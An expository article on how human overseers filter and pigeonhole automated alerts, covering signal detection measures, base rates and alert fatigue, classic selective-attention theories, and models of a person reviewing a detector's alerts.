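# How human overseers filter and categorise automated alerts before processing them

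## Alerts, overseers and the measures used to study them

An automated alert is a message that a machine sends to prompt a person to check or decide something. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's oxygen level drops. A refinery's control system lights up when a pump overheats, a radar display flashes when two aircraft are converging, and network-monitoring software adds a line to a queue when traffic resembles an attack. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, send permission prompts to get approval before actions such as deleting a file. The overseer is the person who receives these messages and decides what to do about them.

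Overseers often receive more alerts than they can examine carefully, so they make much of their decision before reading an alert closely. They do this in two ways, which can look identical to an observer. In filtering, an overseer discards alerts by a surface feature, such as which machine sent them or where they appear on the screen, without taking in their content. In categorising, which the British psychologist Donald Broadbent called pigeonholing, the overseer reads a little of an alert, guesses from experience what sort it is, and acts on the guess.

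Terms vary between fields. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) distinguishes them by timing: an alarm indicates a danger already present, an alert indicates one that may arrive soon, and a warning is a standing notice of a fixed hazard such as a closed runway. Hospitals and control rooms tend to use "alarm" for nearly everything. In its broad sense, "alert" covers all of these.

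### Hits, misses and thresholds

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how a person or a device separates real events from noise. It defines four outcomes, which a kitchen smoke detector can illustrate. If there is a fire, sounding is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If there is no fire, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct rejection.

The detector measures the density of smoke particles in the air. Fires usually produce many more particles than cooking does, but the ranges overlap, so no threshold gets every case right. The detector's performance depends on two separate properties. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart fires and non-fires lie on the scale of evidence, and a better sensor increases it. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the detector sounds, and a manufacturer can change it without changing the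 sensor. Lowering the criterion makes the detector catch more fires but also give more false alarms during cooking.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of case. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and it follows from the hit rate H (the share of real events that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-events that it flags):

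d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that catches 99% of events and wrongly flags 5% of everything else has a d′ of about 3.97, which is very good. Theorists often express the criterion as β, the height of the "event" curve divided by the height of the "no event" curve at the threshold. For this detector β is about 0.26, so at its threshold it sounds on evidence that is nearly four times likelier when nothing is wrong.

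The same measures apply to the overseer, who has to decide whether to believe each alert. A nurse who is bad at telling real alerts from false ones has low sensitivity and will miss emergencies. A nurse who is good at telling them apart will also miss emergencies if she has a high criterion, meaning that she is unwilling to leave her current patient without strong evidence that an alert is real.

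### Why detectors over-report

Designers usually set the criterion low. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe this as the engineering fail-safe approach, and the reasoning behind it is simple: where safety is at stake, a missed event usually does more harm than a false alarm. (The criterion that is best overall depends on these costs and on how common the event is.)

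Time is another reason. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes the trade-off for collision warnings in cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time and distance to react, but it is also more likely to prove unnecessary, because the sensor may be mistaken or the other car may move out of the way.

In network security, the motive for over-reporting is coverage. An analyst can write a detection rule that matches one known attack exactly, or one that matches a general characteristic of attacks in the hope of catching variants too. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of such rules in security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's networks), found that general rules significantly increased analysts' unnecessary workload, as did rules that fail to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. It also reports that one centre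 could reduce the workload without losing coverage by applying better design principles, which suggests that some over-reporting comes from poor rule-writing and adds no safety.

### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A false alert reports a condition that does not exist, as when a faulty sensor reports smoke in clean air. A nuisance alert is technically correct but calls for no action. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has correctly detected smoke, but the people in the house call it a false alarm because there was no fire. Whether the alarm is false depends on whether the event of interest is smoke or fire.

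Air traffic control produces many alerts of this sort. Two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may point at each other before each turns onto its own final path. The software projects their current courses, predicts a collision and raises an alert, although both aircraft are where they should be. At other times the controller has already seen the problem and planned a correction, but the system cannot take that into account. Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that, away from airports, 62% of alerts about converging aircraft and 91% of alerts about low altitude needed no intervention by the controller. Nearer to airports, the shares were 44% and 61%. Many of those alerts may have been correct by the system's own rule, so these shares should not be read as error rates.

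Security analysts make a similar distinction. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts of a working security operations centre. A benign trigger is like burnt toast setting off a smoke alarm. The alert correctly matches its rule, perhaps on outdated software, but the organisation has decided to tolerate the condition.

People respond differently to false alarms with a visible cause than to ones that seem random. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, some of them with a collision warning system that was right only 5 times in 17. For one group, the other 12 warnings accompanied something visible, such as a vehicle drifting towards the driver's lane and then moving back. For another group, they came apparently at random. Drivers braked for 82% of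 the understandable warnings and 35% of the random ones. Part of that gap is due to the drifting vehicle, which could make a driver brake even without a warning. The vehicle less easily explains the difference in trust. On a five-point scale, drivers gave the system with understandable errors 3.8 and the one with random errors 2.5, though the two were equally accurate. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because only 16 drivers used each system.

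Studies also label alerts differently. Lees and Lee call the understandable warnings "unnecessary" and reserve "nuisance" for alerts that the designer never intended, while Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, use "nuisance" for an alarm about a problem that the operator is already managing. A figure for nuisance alerts in one field may therefore have no counterpart in another.

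### Why most alerts about rare events are untrue

The base rate is the share of monitored cases in which the event of interest is present. When it is low, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose that the event is present in 0.1% of cases, and take the detector from before, which catches 99% of events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 events, and the detector flags 99 of them. There are also 99,900 cases without the event, and it flags 5% of those, which is 4,995. The overseer therefore receives 5,094 alerts, of which 99 are true. That is about 1.9%, and this share is the positive predictive value. In general, for a base rate p,

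positive predictive value = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

A detector that caught every event would hardly change the result, because it would add only one true alert to five thousand alerts. The result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. The table compares the detector with one that is identical except for a stricter criterion, which reduces the share of non-events it wrongly flags from 5% to 0.1%.

| Among 100,000 cases | Low criterion | High criterion |
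|---|---|---|
| Hits | 99 | 81 |
| Misses | 1 | 19 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 100 |
| Correct rejections | 94,905 | 99,800 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.9% | 45% |

The overseer's queue shrinks from 5,094 alerts to 181, and nearly half of the remaining alerts are now worth reading. But 18 more events are missed, which few designers would accept if each event were a cardiac arrest.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) uses an invented air cargo scanner to show how developers and operators can disagree about the same machine while both describing it correctly. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 500 harmless items. The developer sees a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, while the operator sees 590 alarms, of which 15% are real. Cazares suggests passing those 590 items to a second, more expensive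 scanner, which raises 108 alarms, 88 of them real. The combined system misses two more threats than the first scanner alone, but 81% of its alarms are true. An overseer who checks alerts by hand does the second scanner's job, and the quality of that check determines how many real events caught by the first stage are then missed.

The problem is old in several fields. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the argument for cars, where collisions are so rare that few warnings will precede one. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of network intrusion detectors. Real figures can be far worse than those in the worked example. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert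 Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

The phrase "false-alarm rate" can mislead because it has two meanings in this literature. In signal detection theory it is the share of non-events that a detector flags, which is 5% in the worked example. Some writers use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 98% in the same example. Cazares points out that the first rate can also be hard to calculate. A cargo scanner checks separate items, so researchers can count the harmless ones it passed. A monitor that runs all day has no such natural unit, so researchers often use the number of false alarms per hour instead.

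### Five fates of an unanswered alert

When a log shows an alert but no response, there are at least five possible explanations. The overseer may have failed to notice the alert, discarded it because of its source, read it and classed it as harmless, checked it against other information and rejected it, or put it off until later.

Failure to perceive is the simplest of these. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, lists several causes from earlier work on control rooms, including a signal too weak against its background, attention directed elsewhere, and too much information. People sometimes cause the failure deliberately. Cazares recounts a fatal 1987 train collision near Baltimore after which investigators found tape around the alarm whistle in the locomotive cab. Whoever taped the whistle had filtered out a whole source of alerts in advance by muffling it.

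Reading and classifying alerts seems to be routine in control rooms. The engineers Stanton describes report that they notice an alarm, accept it and judge fairly quickly whether to ignore it, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate it. Even when an alarm seems to need investigation, they may first try to cancel it "just to see what happens". These are the engineers' own accounts, and people do not always know how they reached a quick decision. Checking goes further than classifying because the overseer looks at the underlying data, which is called a cross-check, and uses them to decide that the alert is wrong.

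A delayed response to a fault is easy to mistake for neglect. Stanton reports experiments by Neville Moray and Ido Rotenberg in which people managing a simulated process looked at a fault many times before acting on it. Moray and Rotenberg considered three explanations: the evidence was too weak to act on, the person was busy with another fault, or the person saw the abnormal value without recognising it as abnormal. They thought being busy with another fault fitted their data best. They could study this delay only because they had recorded eye movements, since a log of control actions would not have shown that people looked at the fault before acting.

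Two overseers can have the same response rate even if one reads every alert and the other ignores some without reading them. For example, two nurses might each receive 100 alerts in a shift and answer 50. The first doesn't read the other 50 because they come from a monitor with a loose sensor. The second reads all 100 and leaves the 50 that look like patients rolling over in bed. If the patient with the loose sensor has a cardiac arrest, only a nurse who reads that monitor's alerts has a chance of noticing that this one looks different.

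Even response counts can be misleading. In many control rooms, operators "accept" an alarm by pressing a key that moves it from an active to a standing state, and they can do this without reading it. Counts can also miss actions, as when an air traffic controller turns an aircraft before the alert sounds and the record shows no response to it.

"Alert fatigue" is the usual term for overseers responding less when they receive many alerts. Ruskin and colleagues, in their 2020 review, define the equivalent term, alarm fatigue, as slower or less frequent responses caused by exposure to too many alarms. Ndichu and colleagues define fatigue more formally for security teams. In their definition, fatigue is present when any of three measures exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts with no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the fall in analysts'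 accuracy over a shift. Both definitions are useful for detecting a problem, but they do not identify the process inside the overseer. If an alert has no decision, the overseer may not have perceived it, may have discarded it, or may not have reached it yet.

An overseer with "alert fatigue" may be tired, or may have habituated, meaning that their response has weakened because the same stimulus keeps recurring. The overseer may also have learned from experience that most alerts are false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, or may have too much else to do. These causes need different remedies. A new alarm sound might help against habituation, but it would do little for an overseer who has correctly learned that 98 out of 100 alerts are false.

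## Psychological theories of early and late selection

The terms "filtering" and "pigeonholing" come from research on attention that began in the early 1950s. Psychologists wanted to know how people follow one message while ignoring others, and how much of an ignored message the brain analyses before dropping it. In early-selection theories, the brain uses a simple physical feature, such as the direction of a sound, to drop unwanted messages before it recognises their words. In late-selection theories, the brain recognises everything that reaches the senses and only then selects what to act on or remember.

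If early selection is right, an overseer who tunes out a source learns nothing from its alerts, however urgent they are. Late selection would allow an important enough alert from any source to get the overseer's attention.

Much of this research had practical origins. Craik and Baddeley (1995), in *Donald E. Broadbent (1926-1993)*, recount that Broadbent noticed while serving in the Royal Air Force that limits of attention made it hard to pick out one call sign among many on the radio, even when hearing was good enough. Early experiments also studied air traffic controllers, who had trouble when two messages arrived at once.

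### What listeners miss in an ignored message

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) first recorded two passages on one tape, read by the same speaker, so that listeners could not use voice or direction to tell them apart. People who tried to repeat one passage separated the two almost entirely, but with great effort, replaying some phrases 10 to 20 times. Cherry thought they relied on knowing which words usually follow which. He then composed passages from newspaper clichés. Listeners who caught a word or two could produce a whole cliché, but they took clichés from both passages in roughly equal numbers.

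The task became easy when Cherry played one passage into each ear, an arrangement called dichotic listening. Listeners could repeat the right-ear passage aloud as they heard it, which is called shadowing. Afterwards they could report very little about the left-ear passage. They had noticed that it was speech, nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's, and always noticed a pure tone, but they could not quote any words. Some mistook speech played backwards for normal speech. When the left-ear passage changed from English to German, listeners said they did not know what language it was in but had assumed it was English.

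Cherry questioned his listeners only at the end, so they may have recognised words and then forgotten them. *Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) describes a later experiment by Norman that supports this possibility. Norman interrupted people while they were shadowing, tested them immediately, and found little difference between their memory for the latest items in the two ears.

### Broadbent's 1958 model

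Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, explained results like Cherry's by treating a person as a communication channel of limited capacity. His comparison was with a Morse buzzer, which cannot send a dot and a dash at the same time. In his model, a sound passes through three stages:

1. All sounds enter a sensory buffer together. The brain analyses them there only for physical features such as pitch, loudness and location. Sounds that go no further fade within seconds.
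2. A filter admits every sound that has one chosen feature, such as coming from the right, and blocks the rest. It works like a switch, so a sound either passes or doesn't.
3. The sounds that pass enter a channel of limited capacity, which recognises words and meanings. It handles one message at a time, and a message that carries more information takes longer.

When the channel is free, the filter can move to another source and retrieve whatever has not yet faded from the buffer. Kahneman illustrates this with a husband absorbed in his newspaper. When his wife asks him a question, he says "What?", then answers before she can repeat it. He had not taken in the question at first, but its sound was still in the buffer.

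Broadbent tested the idea by playing three digits into one ear and three into the other, in simultaneous pairs. For example, one ear might hear 7-2-8 while the other hears 9-4-5. At about two pairs a second, people usually report all the digits from one ear and then all those from the other. They do worse if they have to report them in pairs, as 7-9, 2-4, 8-5. The model explains this because the filter has to move only once when people report by ear, but several times when they report in pairs. But people may group sounds from the same place together, as they group dots on a page, which would explain the result without a filter.

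The model also covers what catches attention when nobody has told the listener where to attend. According to Broadbent, a sound is more likely to pass the filter if, for example, it is loud, high-pitched or from a source the listener has not heard recently. Selection also depends on internal states such as hunger, which makes an animal more likely to select signs of food.

Broadbent saw a connection between his filter theory and the work of people who watch many instruments. In an experiment by Mackworth and Mackworth, people watched cards appear in a row of windows and compared the symbols on each card with those on a fixed card. They made more errors when more cards appeared per minute, and also when the same number of cards was spread over more windows. Broadbent estimated that doubling the number of machines a worker watches will roughly double the errors even if each machine signals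 half as often, mainly because independent machines more often signal at the same moment. But he admitted that he had not fully worked out how these results related to his filter. A "source" in the window experiment is not quite the same as a "channel" in the listening experiments.

### Ignored words that get through

The filter in this model cannot recognise words, so the model is wrong if people respond to the meaning of something in the ignored ear. Within two years of its publication, three experiments had found that they sometimes do.

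Moray (1959), in *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, had people repeat aloud a message played to one ear while he played instructions to the other. They were much more likely to notice the instructions when their own name came first. In a preregistered replication, Röer and Cowan (2021) also found that people's own names briefly captured their attention. Unexpected words did not, so surprise alone does not seem to be enough.

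Gray and Wedderburn (1960) split short phrases between the ears. One ear might hear "mice, three, cheese" while the other heard "six, eat, two". According to the model, people should report one ear and then the other, but they tended to put "mice eat cheese" together. This result does not rule out the model, because people may have heard the items ear by ear and rearranged them when they answered, to avoid saying something as awkward as "mice three cheese".

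That explanation doesn't fit the results of *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening* (Treisman, 1960). Treisman had people shadow a passage in one ear while a different passage played in the other, and swapped the two partway through. After the swap, people occasionally followed the original passage into the wrong ear for a word or two before switching back. They did this more often when the preceding words made the next word easy to predict, and most didn't know they had made a mistake. Shadowing leaves little time to rearrange words, so something about the words in the ignored ear must have registered as they arrived.

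The same thing happens in reading. Kahneman describes an experiment by Neisser in which people read a text aloud and ignored words printed in red beneath each line. Afterwards they could not recognise the red words, even ones that appeared several times, but two-thirds of them noticed their own name.

Broadbent accepted that his model needed changing. Craik and Baddeley called the results a paradox because the brain had apparently analysed the content of a message before selecting it.

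### Treisman's attenuation theory

Treisman kept the filter but proposed that it weakens unwanted messages instead of blocking them. Every message then reaches a mental dictionary in which each word has its own threshold. A person perceives a word when the evidence for it exceeds that threshold. A weakened message seldom provides enough evidence, which is why Cherry's listeners could not quote any words from the ignored ear.

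Some words, however, have lower thresholds than others. A person's own name has a permanently low threshold, so even a faint trace of it is enough for them to notice it. Context temporarily lowers other thresholds. After "the cat sat on the", the threshold for "mat" falls, and a listener may pick up the word from the ear they are ignoring. The theory therefore explains why people miss nearly everything in an ignored message and why the words they do notice tend to be important or expected.

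### Deutsch and Deutsch's late selection

Deutsch and Deutsch (1963), in *Attention*, drew a more radical conclusion from the same experiments. A filter that lets a name through must be able to recognise names, and one that follows a sentence from ear to ear must understand sentences. Such a filter would be about as complicated as the system it is supposed to protect from overload. They thought it simpler to suppose that every message reaches the same recognition system, whether or not the person attends to it.

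They found support in a comparison by Howarth and Ellis, who showed that people can hear their own name through noise more easily than other names. This advantage was about the same size in Moray's experiment and in another experiment on people who were asleep. If a name has the same advantage in all three conditions, one recognition system probably serves all three.

A late-selection theory has to explain how the brain chooses among all the signals it has recognised. Comparing each signal with every other would require an enormous number of comparisons. Deutsch and Deutsch suggested a method that needs fewer comparisons, which they explained with a group of boys standing under a board that moves lightly up and down. The board comes to rest on the tallest boy's head, so he can feel that he is the tallest without anyone measuring the boys. Signals work in the same way, with importance in place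 of height. The most important signal sets the level, and only a signal at that level reaches awareness, memory or action. If a more important signal arrives, it raises the level and replaces the previous one.

How awake a person is also matters in this theory. A sleeping mother may respond to her baby's cry and to little else, because only a very important signal can rouse her.

The theory also predicts that people will sometimes mistake something similar for an important signal. For example, a nurse who is anxious about one patient's monitor would be more likely to think she hears it when a different monitor sounds.

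### Experiments that separate the two theories

Treisman's theory and late selection both explain why people notice their names. If listeners are told to listen for an ordinary word, late selection predicts that they will detect it about equally well in either ear, whereas Treisman's theory predicts that they will do much worse in the ignored ear.

Treisman and Geffen (1967) asked participants to shadow the message in one ear, repeating it aloud, and to tap whenever they heard a target word in either ear. Kahneman reports that participants detected 87% of the targets in the shadowed ear and 8% in the other. Deutsch and Deutsch objected that the comparison was unfair because participants had to both repeat and tap for targets in the shadowed ear, but only tap for those in the other. The extra response could have made the shadowed targets more important to the listener.

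Treisman and Riley (1969) met this objection by requiring the same response to targets in both ears. People shadowed a list of digits in one ear and had to stop speaking as soon as they heard a letter in either. They detected 76% of the letters in the shadowed ear and 33% in the other. The gap is smaller but still large, and Deutsch and Deutsch's explanation no longer accounts for it. A filter that blocks the ignored ear completely can't explain the 33% either, but the result fits a filter that weakens messages. When the letters were in a different voice from the digits, people detected every letter in the ignored ear, just as Cherry's listeners had noticed changes of voice.

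Late selection also does not explain why people find it far harder to choose a message by its meaning than by the ear it arrives in. They can follow a message in the right ear with little trouble, but they struggle to follow one in English when the same voice is also speaking French from the same place. If the brain recognised every word before selecting, the meaning would already be available, and choosing by meaning should be at least as easy as choosing by ear. Kahneman considered this an obvious weakness of the theory. A later version by Norman could explain why choosing by ear need not be harder, but not why it is easier.

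The evidence is mixed. Corteen and Wood first gave people electric shocks along with the names of cities. Later, city names played to the ear they were ignoring often changed their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, although they never reported hearing the names. Late selection explains this directly. Treisman's theory can explain it only if the shocks lowered the thresholds for the names and if a word can affect the body without reaching awareness.

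Even when people try to attend to both ears, they often miss one of two targets that arrive together. Moray and O'Brien had people press one key for a letter in the left ear and another for a letter in the right. When letters arrived in both ears at once, they pressed at least one key 99% of the time but both keys only 17% of the time. This suggests that an overseer may miss one alert because another sounded at the same moment, without deciding to ignore its source.

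### Filtering and pigeonholing in the 1971 revision

Broadbent revised his account in *Decision and Stress* (1971). He kept the filter, in the weaker form Treisman had proposed, and added pigeonholing. According to Craik and Baddeley, his revision tied filtering to sensitivity (d′) and pigeonholing to the criterion (β).

Filtering selects information by its source. A listener who attends to the right ear receives good evidence about everything played to that ear and poor evidence about everything played to the left, so sensitivity (d′) is lower for the left ear.

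Pigeonholing selects by category. A listener who expects to hear a digit will accept weaker evidence that a sound was a digit. This lowers the criterion for "digit" but leaves d′ unchanged, because the evidence is no better. The listener detects more digits but also hears digits that nobody spoke. Pigeonholing can work on a source that the filter has weakened, which is how people can hear their own name in the ear they are ignoring.

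An invented example shows how the two differ in practice. A radio operator has to say whether each burst of speech contained a certain call sign. The table assumes bell curves of equal width, as in the smoke-detector example.

| Operator's situation | Call signs caught | False reports | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending, with no expectation | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
| Attending to another channel (filtering) | 69% | 31% | 1 | 1 |
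| Expecting this call sign (pigeonholing) | 93% | 31% | 2 | 0.37 |
| Expecting something else (pigeonholing) | 69% | 7% | 2 | 2.7 |

An operator who has tuned out the channel and one who expects something else both miss 31% of the call signs, but they differ in how often they report a call sign that wasn't there. The first does so in 31% of the bursts without the call sign, because the evidence is poor, while the second does so in only 7%, because that operator takes a lot of convincing. Researchers who want to know whether overseers filter or pigeonhole therefore need to measure how often they respond when nothing is wrong, as well as how often they miss real problems.

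Broadbent and Gregory (1963), in *Division of Attention and the Decision Theory of Signal Detection*, had already found the pattern expected of filtering. Their listeners judged whether a faint tone was present in noise in one ear while digits arrived in the other. When listeners had to divide their attention between the tone and the digits, d′ fell and β did not change, meaning that they became worse at hearing the tone but no more reluctant to report it. This counts against late selection, which attributes the neglect of an unattended signal to a change of criterion. Kahneman cites this experiment among several showing that attention affects how well people discriminate signals.

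Signal detection measures do not always give a clear answer. When Moray and O'Brien asked people to concentrate on one ear, d′ was much lower for the other, but the analysis was not conclusive because the listeners made so few false alarms. With so few, a small change in their number can alter the estimate of d′ a great deal. A defender of late selection can also propose two criteria, one for recognising a word and another for pressing a key, and choose them to fit almost any result. Kahneman complained that this makes the theory impossible to test.

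Selecting by category is usually less effective than selecting by source. If an experimenter flashes a mixed array of letters and digits, people can report the items in one row but cannot pick out only the digits. To tell whether an item is a digit, they first have to identify it, which takes most of the processing that selection was supposed to avoid.

### Perceptual load

By the 1990s, experiments supported both early and late selection. In *Perceptual Load as a Necessary Condition for Selective Attention*, Lavie (1995) proposed that both occur, depending on how much perceptual work a task requires. A demanding task uses up a person's perceptual capacity, leaving none for distractions, so selection is early. An easy task leaves spare capacity that automatically goes to whatever else is present, so the person perceives distractions and has to reject them later.

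In Lavie's experiments, people searched a screen for a target letter while a distracting letter appeared off to one side. A distractor that called for the wrong response slowed people down when the target was alone, but had much less effect when several other letters surrounded the target and made the search harder.

Kahneman had similarly proposed in 1973 that people ignore irrelevant sounds better when their main task takes more effort, and cited an experiment by Zelnicker. Participants repeated groups of digits while hearing their own voice played back a fifth of a second late, which often causes stuttering. They stuttered less when they also had to listen to new digits as they spoke. The harder task seems to have left less capacity for processing the delayed voice.

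The main objection to Lavie's account is that her harder displays also contained more letters. *Diluting the Burden of Load* (Tsal and Benoni, 2010) argued that the extra letters weaken the distractor's effect by competing with it, whatever the load. The study used displays with many letters in which the target's colour made it easy to find. Lavie's account predicts that the distractor will interfere when load is this low, but here it did not interfere. Lavie and Torralbo replied that people may have used their spare capacity on the other letters. Critics also point out that perceptual load has no independent measure. If researchers call a task "high load" because distractors have no effect in it, no result could contradict the theory.

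If the account holds, overseers might not hear an alarm during a difficult procedure but find the same alarm distracting during a quiet shift. They would also notice least when they are busiest, which is often when an alert matters most.

### Templates for finding and templates for classifying

Zivony and Eimer (2022), in *Categorization Templates Modulate Selective Attention*, describe a modern version of Broadbent's two mechanisms. People use a search template to find an item and a categorisation template to classify it. For example, a driver finds a speed-limit sign by its shape and colour, and then has to read the number. Zivony and Eimer note that other researchers have called these two processes "filtering" and "pigeonholing".

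In most current theories, the search template guides attention to an item, the brain stores the item in working memory, and the categorisation template applies only after that. Zivony and Eimer suspected that categorisation starts earlier and affects what the person perceives.

To test this, they showed people two rapid streams of letters and digits, one on each side of a screen. Each character appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 50-millisecond gap. People had to report the digit that appeared inside a particular shape, such as a circle. The shape was the search template and the set of possible digits was the categorisation template. The researchers varied the character that came straight after the target. People should have ignored that character because it had no circle around it and so did not match the search template.

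They could not fully do so. People reported the target most accurately when the next character was a letter, less accurately when it was a digit that could not have been a target, and least accurately when it was a digit that could have been. The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. One component of this activity, the N2pc, appears about 200 milliseconds after the appearance of an item that a person attends to, and before signs that the item has entered working memory. It lasted longer when the next character matched the categorisation template. The researchers propose that a digit that could have been a target prolongs the burst of attention that the target started, and then competes with the target for a place in memory. Further experiments gave them reason to reject the alternative explanation that such digits attract attention by themselves.

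If they are right, an expected category both lowers the amount of evidence a person demands and changes how thoroughly the brain processes what the person is looking at. Broadbent's division, in which source affects sensitivity and category affects only the criterion, may then be too simple. A change in d′ would not prove that a person had selected by source.

### From brief sounds to written alerts

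Researchers built all these theories on brief sights and sounds. Cherry's words were gone once he had played them, Broadbent's buffer holds a sound for seconds, and Zivony and Eimer's characters stayed on the screen for a twentieth of a second. A cockpit alarm that sounds while the pilot is busy is fairly close to these conditions. A written alert in a security queue differs because it stays on the screen, the analyst can reread it, and judging it may take several minutes and a search through other records.

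Several parts of the theory become doubtful when an alert lasts that long. Early researchers preferred to study hearing partly because people cannot turn their ears away from a headphone, so any selection had to happen in the brain. People looking at a screen, however, select mainly by moving their eyes. Kahneman doubted whether a filter that opens one channel and closes the others suited vision at all, and asked what the channel would be when someone reads a book.

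Source and content are also harder to separate in alerts. An alert's colour and screen position are physical features of the sort Broadbent had in mind, but the name of the machine that sent it is a word, which an analyst has to read in order to skip every alert from that machine. This still counts as filtering, but the listening experiments do not show that the analyst's brain is doing what a listener's does.

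Some evidence suggests that the laboratory tasks measure an ability that matters at work. Kahneman and his colleagues tested how well people could switch attention from one ear to the other on a signal. Those who made more errors just after the switch tended to be less proficient as military pilots or to have worse safety records as bus drivers. But flying and driving, like the test, require quick reactions to brief events, so we can infer little from the result about how people read a queue of alerts.

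Broadbent himself came to doubt that findings about attention carry over easily from one task to another. In *The Complexity of Human Performance* (1989), he looked back on *Decision and Stress* and wrote that research in the 1960s had shown that "everything depends on almost everything else". For example, the effect of prolonged work on signal detection depends on how many false alarms the task allows. *A selective review of selective attention research from the past century* (2001) likewise treats selective attention as a family of problems rather than a single process.

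The claim that overseers filter or pigeonhole written alerts is an analogy and needs its own evidence. Eye-tracking could show whether an analyst looked at an alert before dismissing it, and a record of what the analyst opened could show whether a judgement rested on the title alone. To find out whether expectations had shifted the analyst's criterion, a researcher would also need to know which alerts were true.

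## Theories of a person monitoring an automated detector

Listeners in the attention experiments heard every sound, whereas an overseer usually works with a machine that has already examined the evidence and selected which cases to report. Whether a real event gets a response depends on both the machine's criterion for reporting a case and the person's criterion for acting on it, and the best setting for one depends on the other.

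### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse how a person works with an automated monitor in automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. The automated monitor tracks the process and raises an alert. The person may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act.

In the simplest version, the person looks only at the cases that the detector reports, like the second scanner in Cazares's cargo example. If their errors are unrelated, the rates multiply:

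joint hit rate = detector's hit rate × person's hit rate

joint false-alarm rate = detector's false-alarm rate × person's false-alarm rate

If a smoke detector catches 99% of events and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and a person reviewing its alerts accepts 84% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones, together they catch 83% of events and wrongly act on 0.8% of the rest. The pair cannot catch more events than the detector alone unless the person also watches the process when the detector gives no alert.

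The rates multiply only if the person has fresh evidence. Sorkin and Woods assumed that the person and the detector monitor partly correlated channels, so some errors appear in both. For example, a nurse who checks a low-oxygen alarm by reading the number on the same monitor will repeat its error if the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. A nurse who looks at the patient's colour and breathing has separate evidence. If two sources each have a d′ of 2, someone who combined them perfectly would reach a d′ of 2.8 if their errors were independent, 2.3 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and only 2 if they were identical. The real gain is smaller because a yes-or-no alert leaves out how strong the detector's evidence was.

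Designers usually choose the setting that gives the detector the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the detector and overseer together, because of how much evidence the overseer should demand before believing an alert.

### The best criterion for an overseer

An overseer who has looked at an alert can act on it or dismiss it. The best criterion depends on how often alerts are true and on what each outcome is worth:

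β* = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) uses the same inputs to set the best threshold for a person or a machine. An overseer judges the alerts themselves, so the overseer's base rate, P(signal), is the share of alerts that are true, which is the detector's positive predictive value.

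The formula comes from comparing the expected gain and expected loss from acting on an alert. If the alert is true, acting gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is false, acting gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The overseer should act when the gain, weighted by the chance that the alert is true, exceeds the loss, weighted by the chance that it is false. β* is the strength of evidence at which the two weighted amounts are equal.

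Suppose that an overseer has a d′ of 2 and that all the payoffs are equal, so the second bracket is 1. If half of the alerts are true, β* is also 1. The hit and false-alarm rates follow from the usual model with bell curves of equal width, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies to a person deciding whether to engage a possible target:

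hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. When β is 1, the overseer catches 84% of real events and wrongly accepts 16% of false alerts.

If only 2% of alerts are true, β* rises to 98 ÷ 2 = 49. Only the criterion has changed, with d′ still at 2, but the same overseer now catches about 17% of real events and wrongly accepts 0.16% of false alerts.

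Among 10,000 such alerts, 200 are true. The overseer acts on 34 of those and on 16 false ones, making about 180 mistakes. An overseer who kept β at 1 would catch 168 real events but would also act on 1,555 false alerts, making nearly 1,600 mistakes. Someone who dismissed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would make 200 mistakes. If all mistakes are equally serious, reading the alerts carefully is therefore hardly better than dismissing them all.

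Inattention instead lowers d′, as with the radio operator attending to another channel. An overseer whose d′ is halved to 1 while β stays at 1 catches 69% of real events and wrongly accepts 31% of false alerts. The attentive overseer with a β of 49 catches only a quarter as many real events, so a low hit rate alone is poor evidence of inattention.

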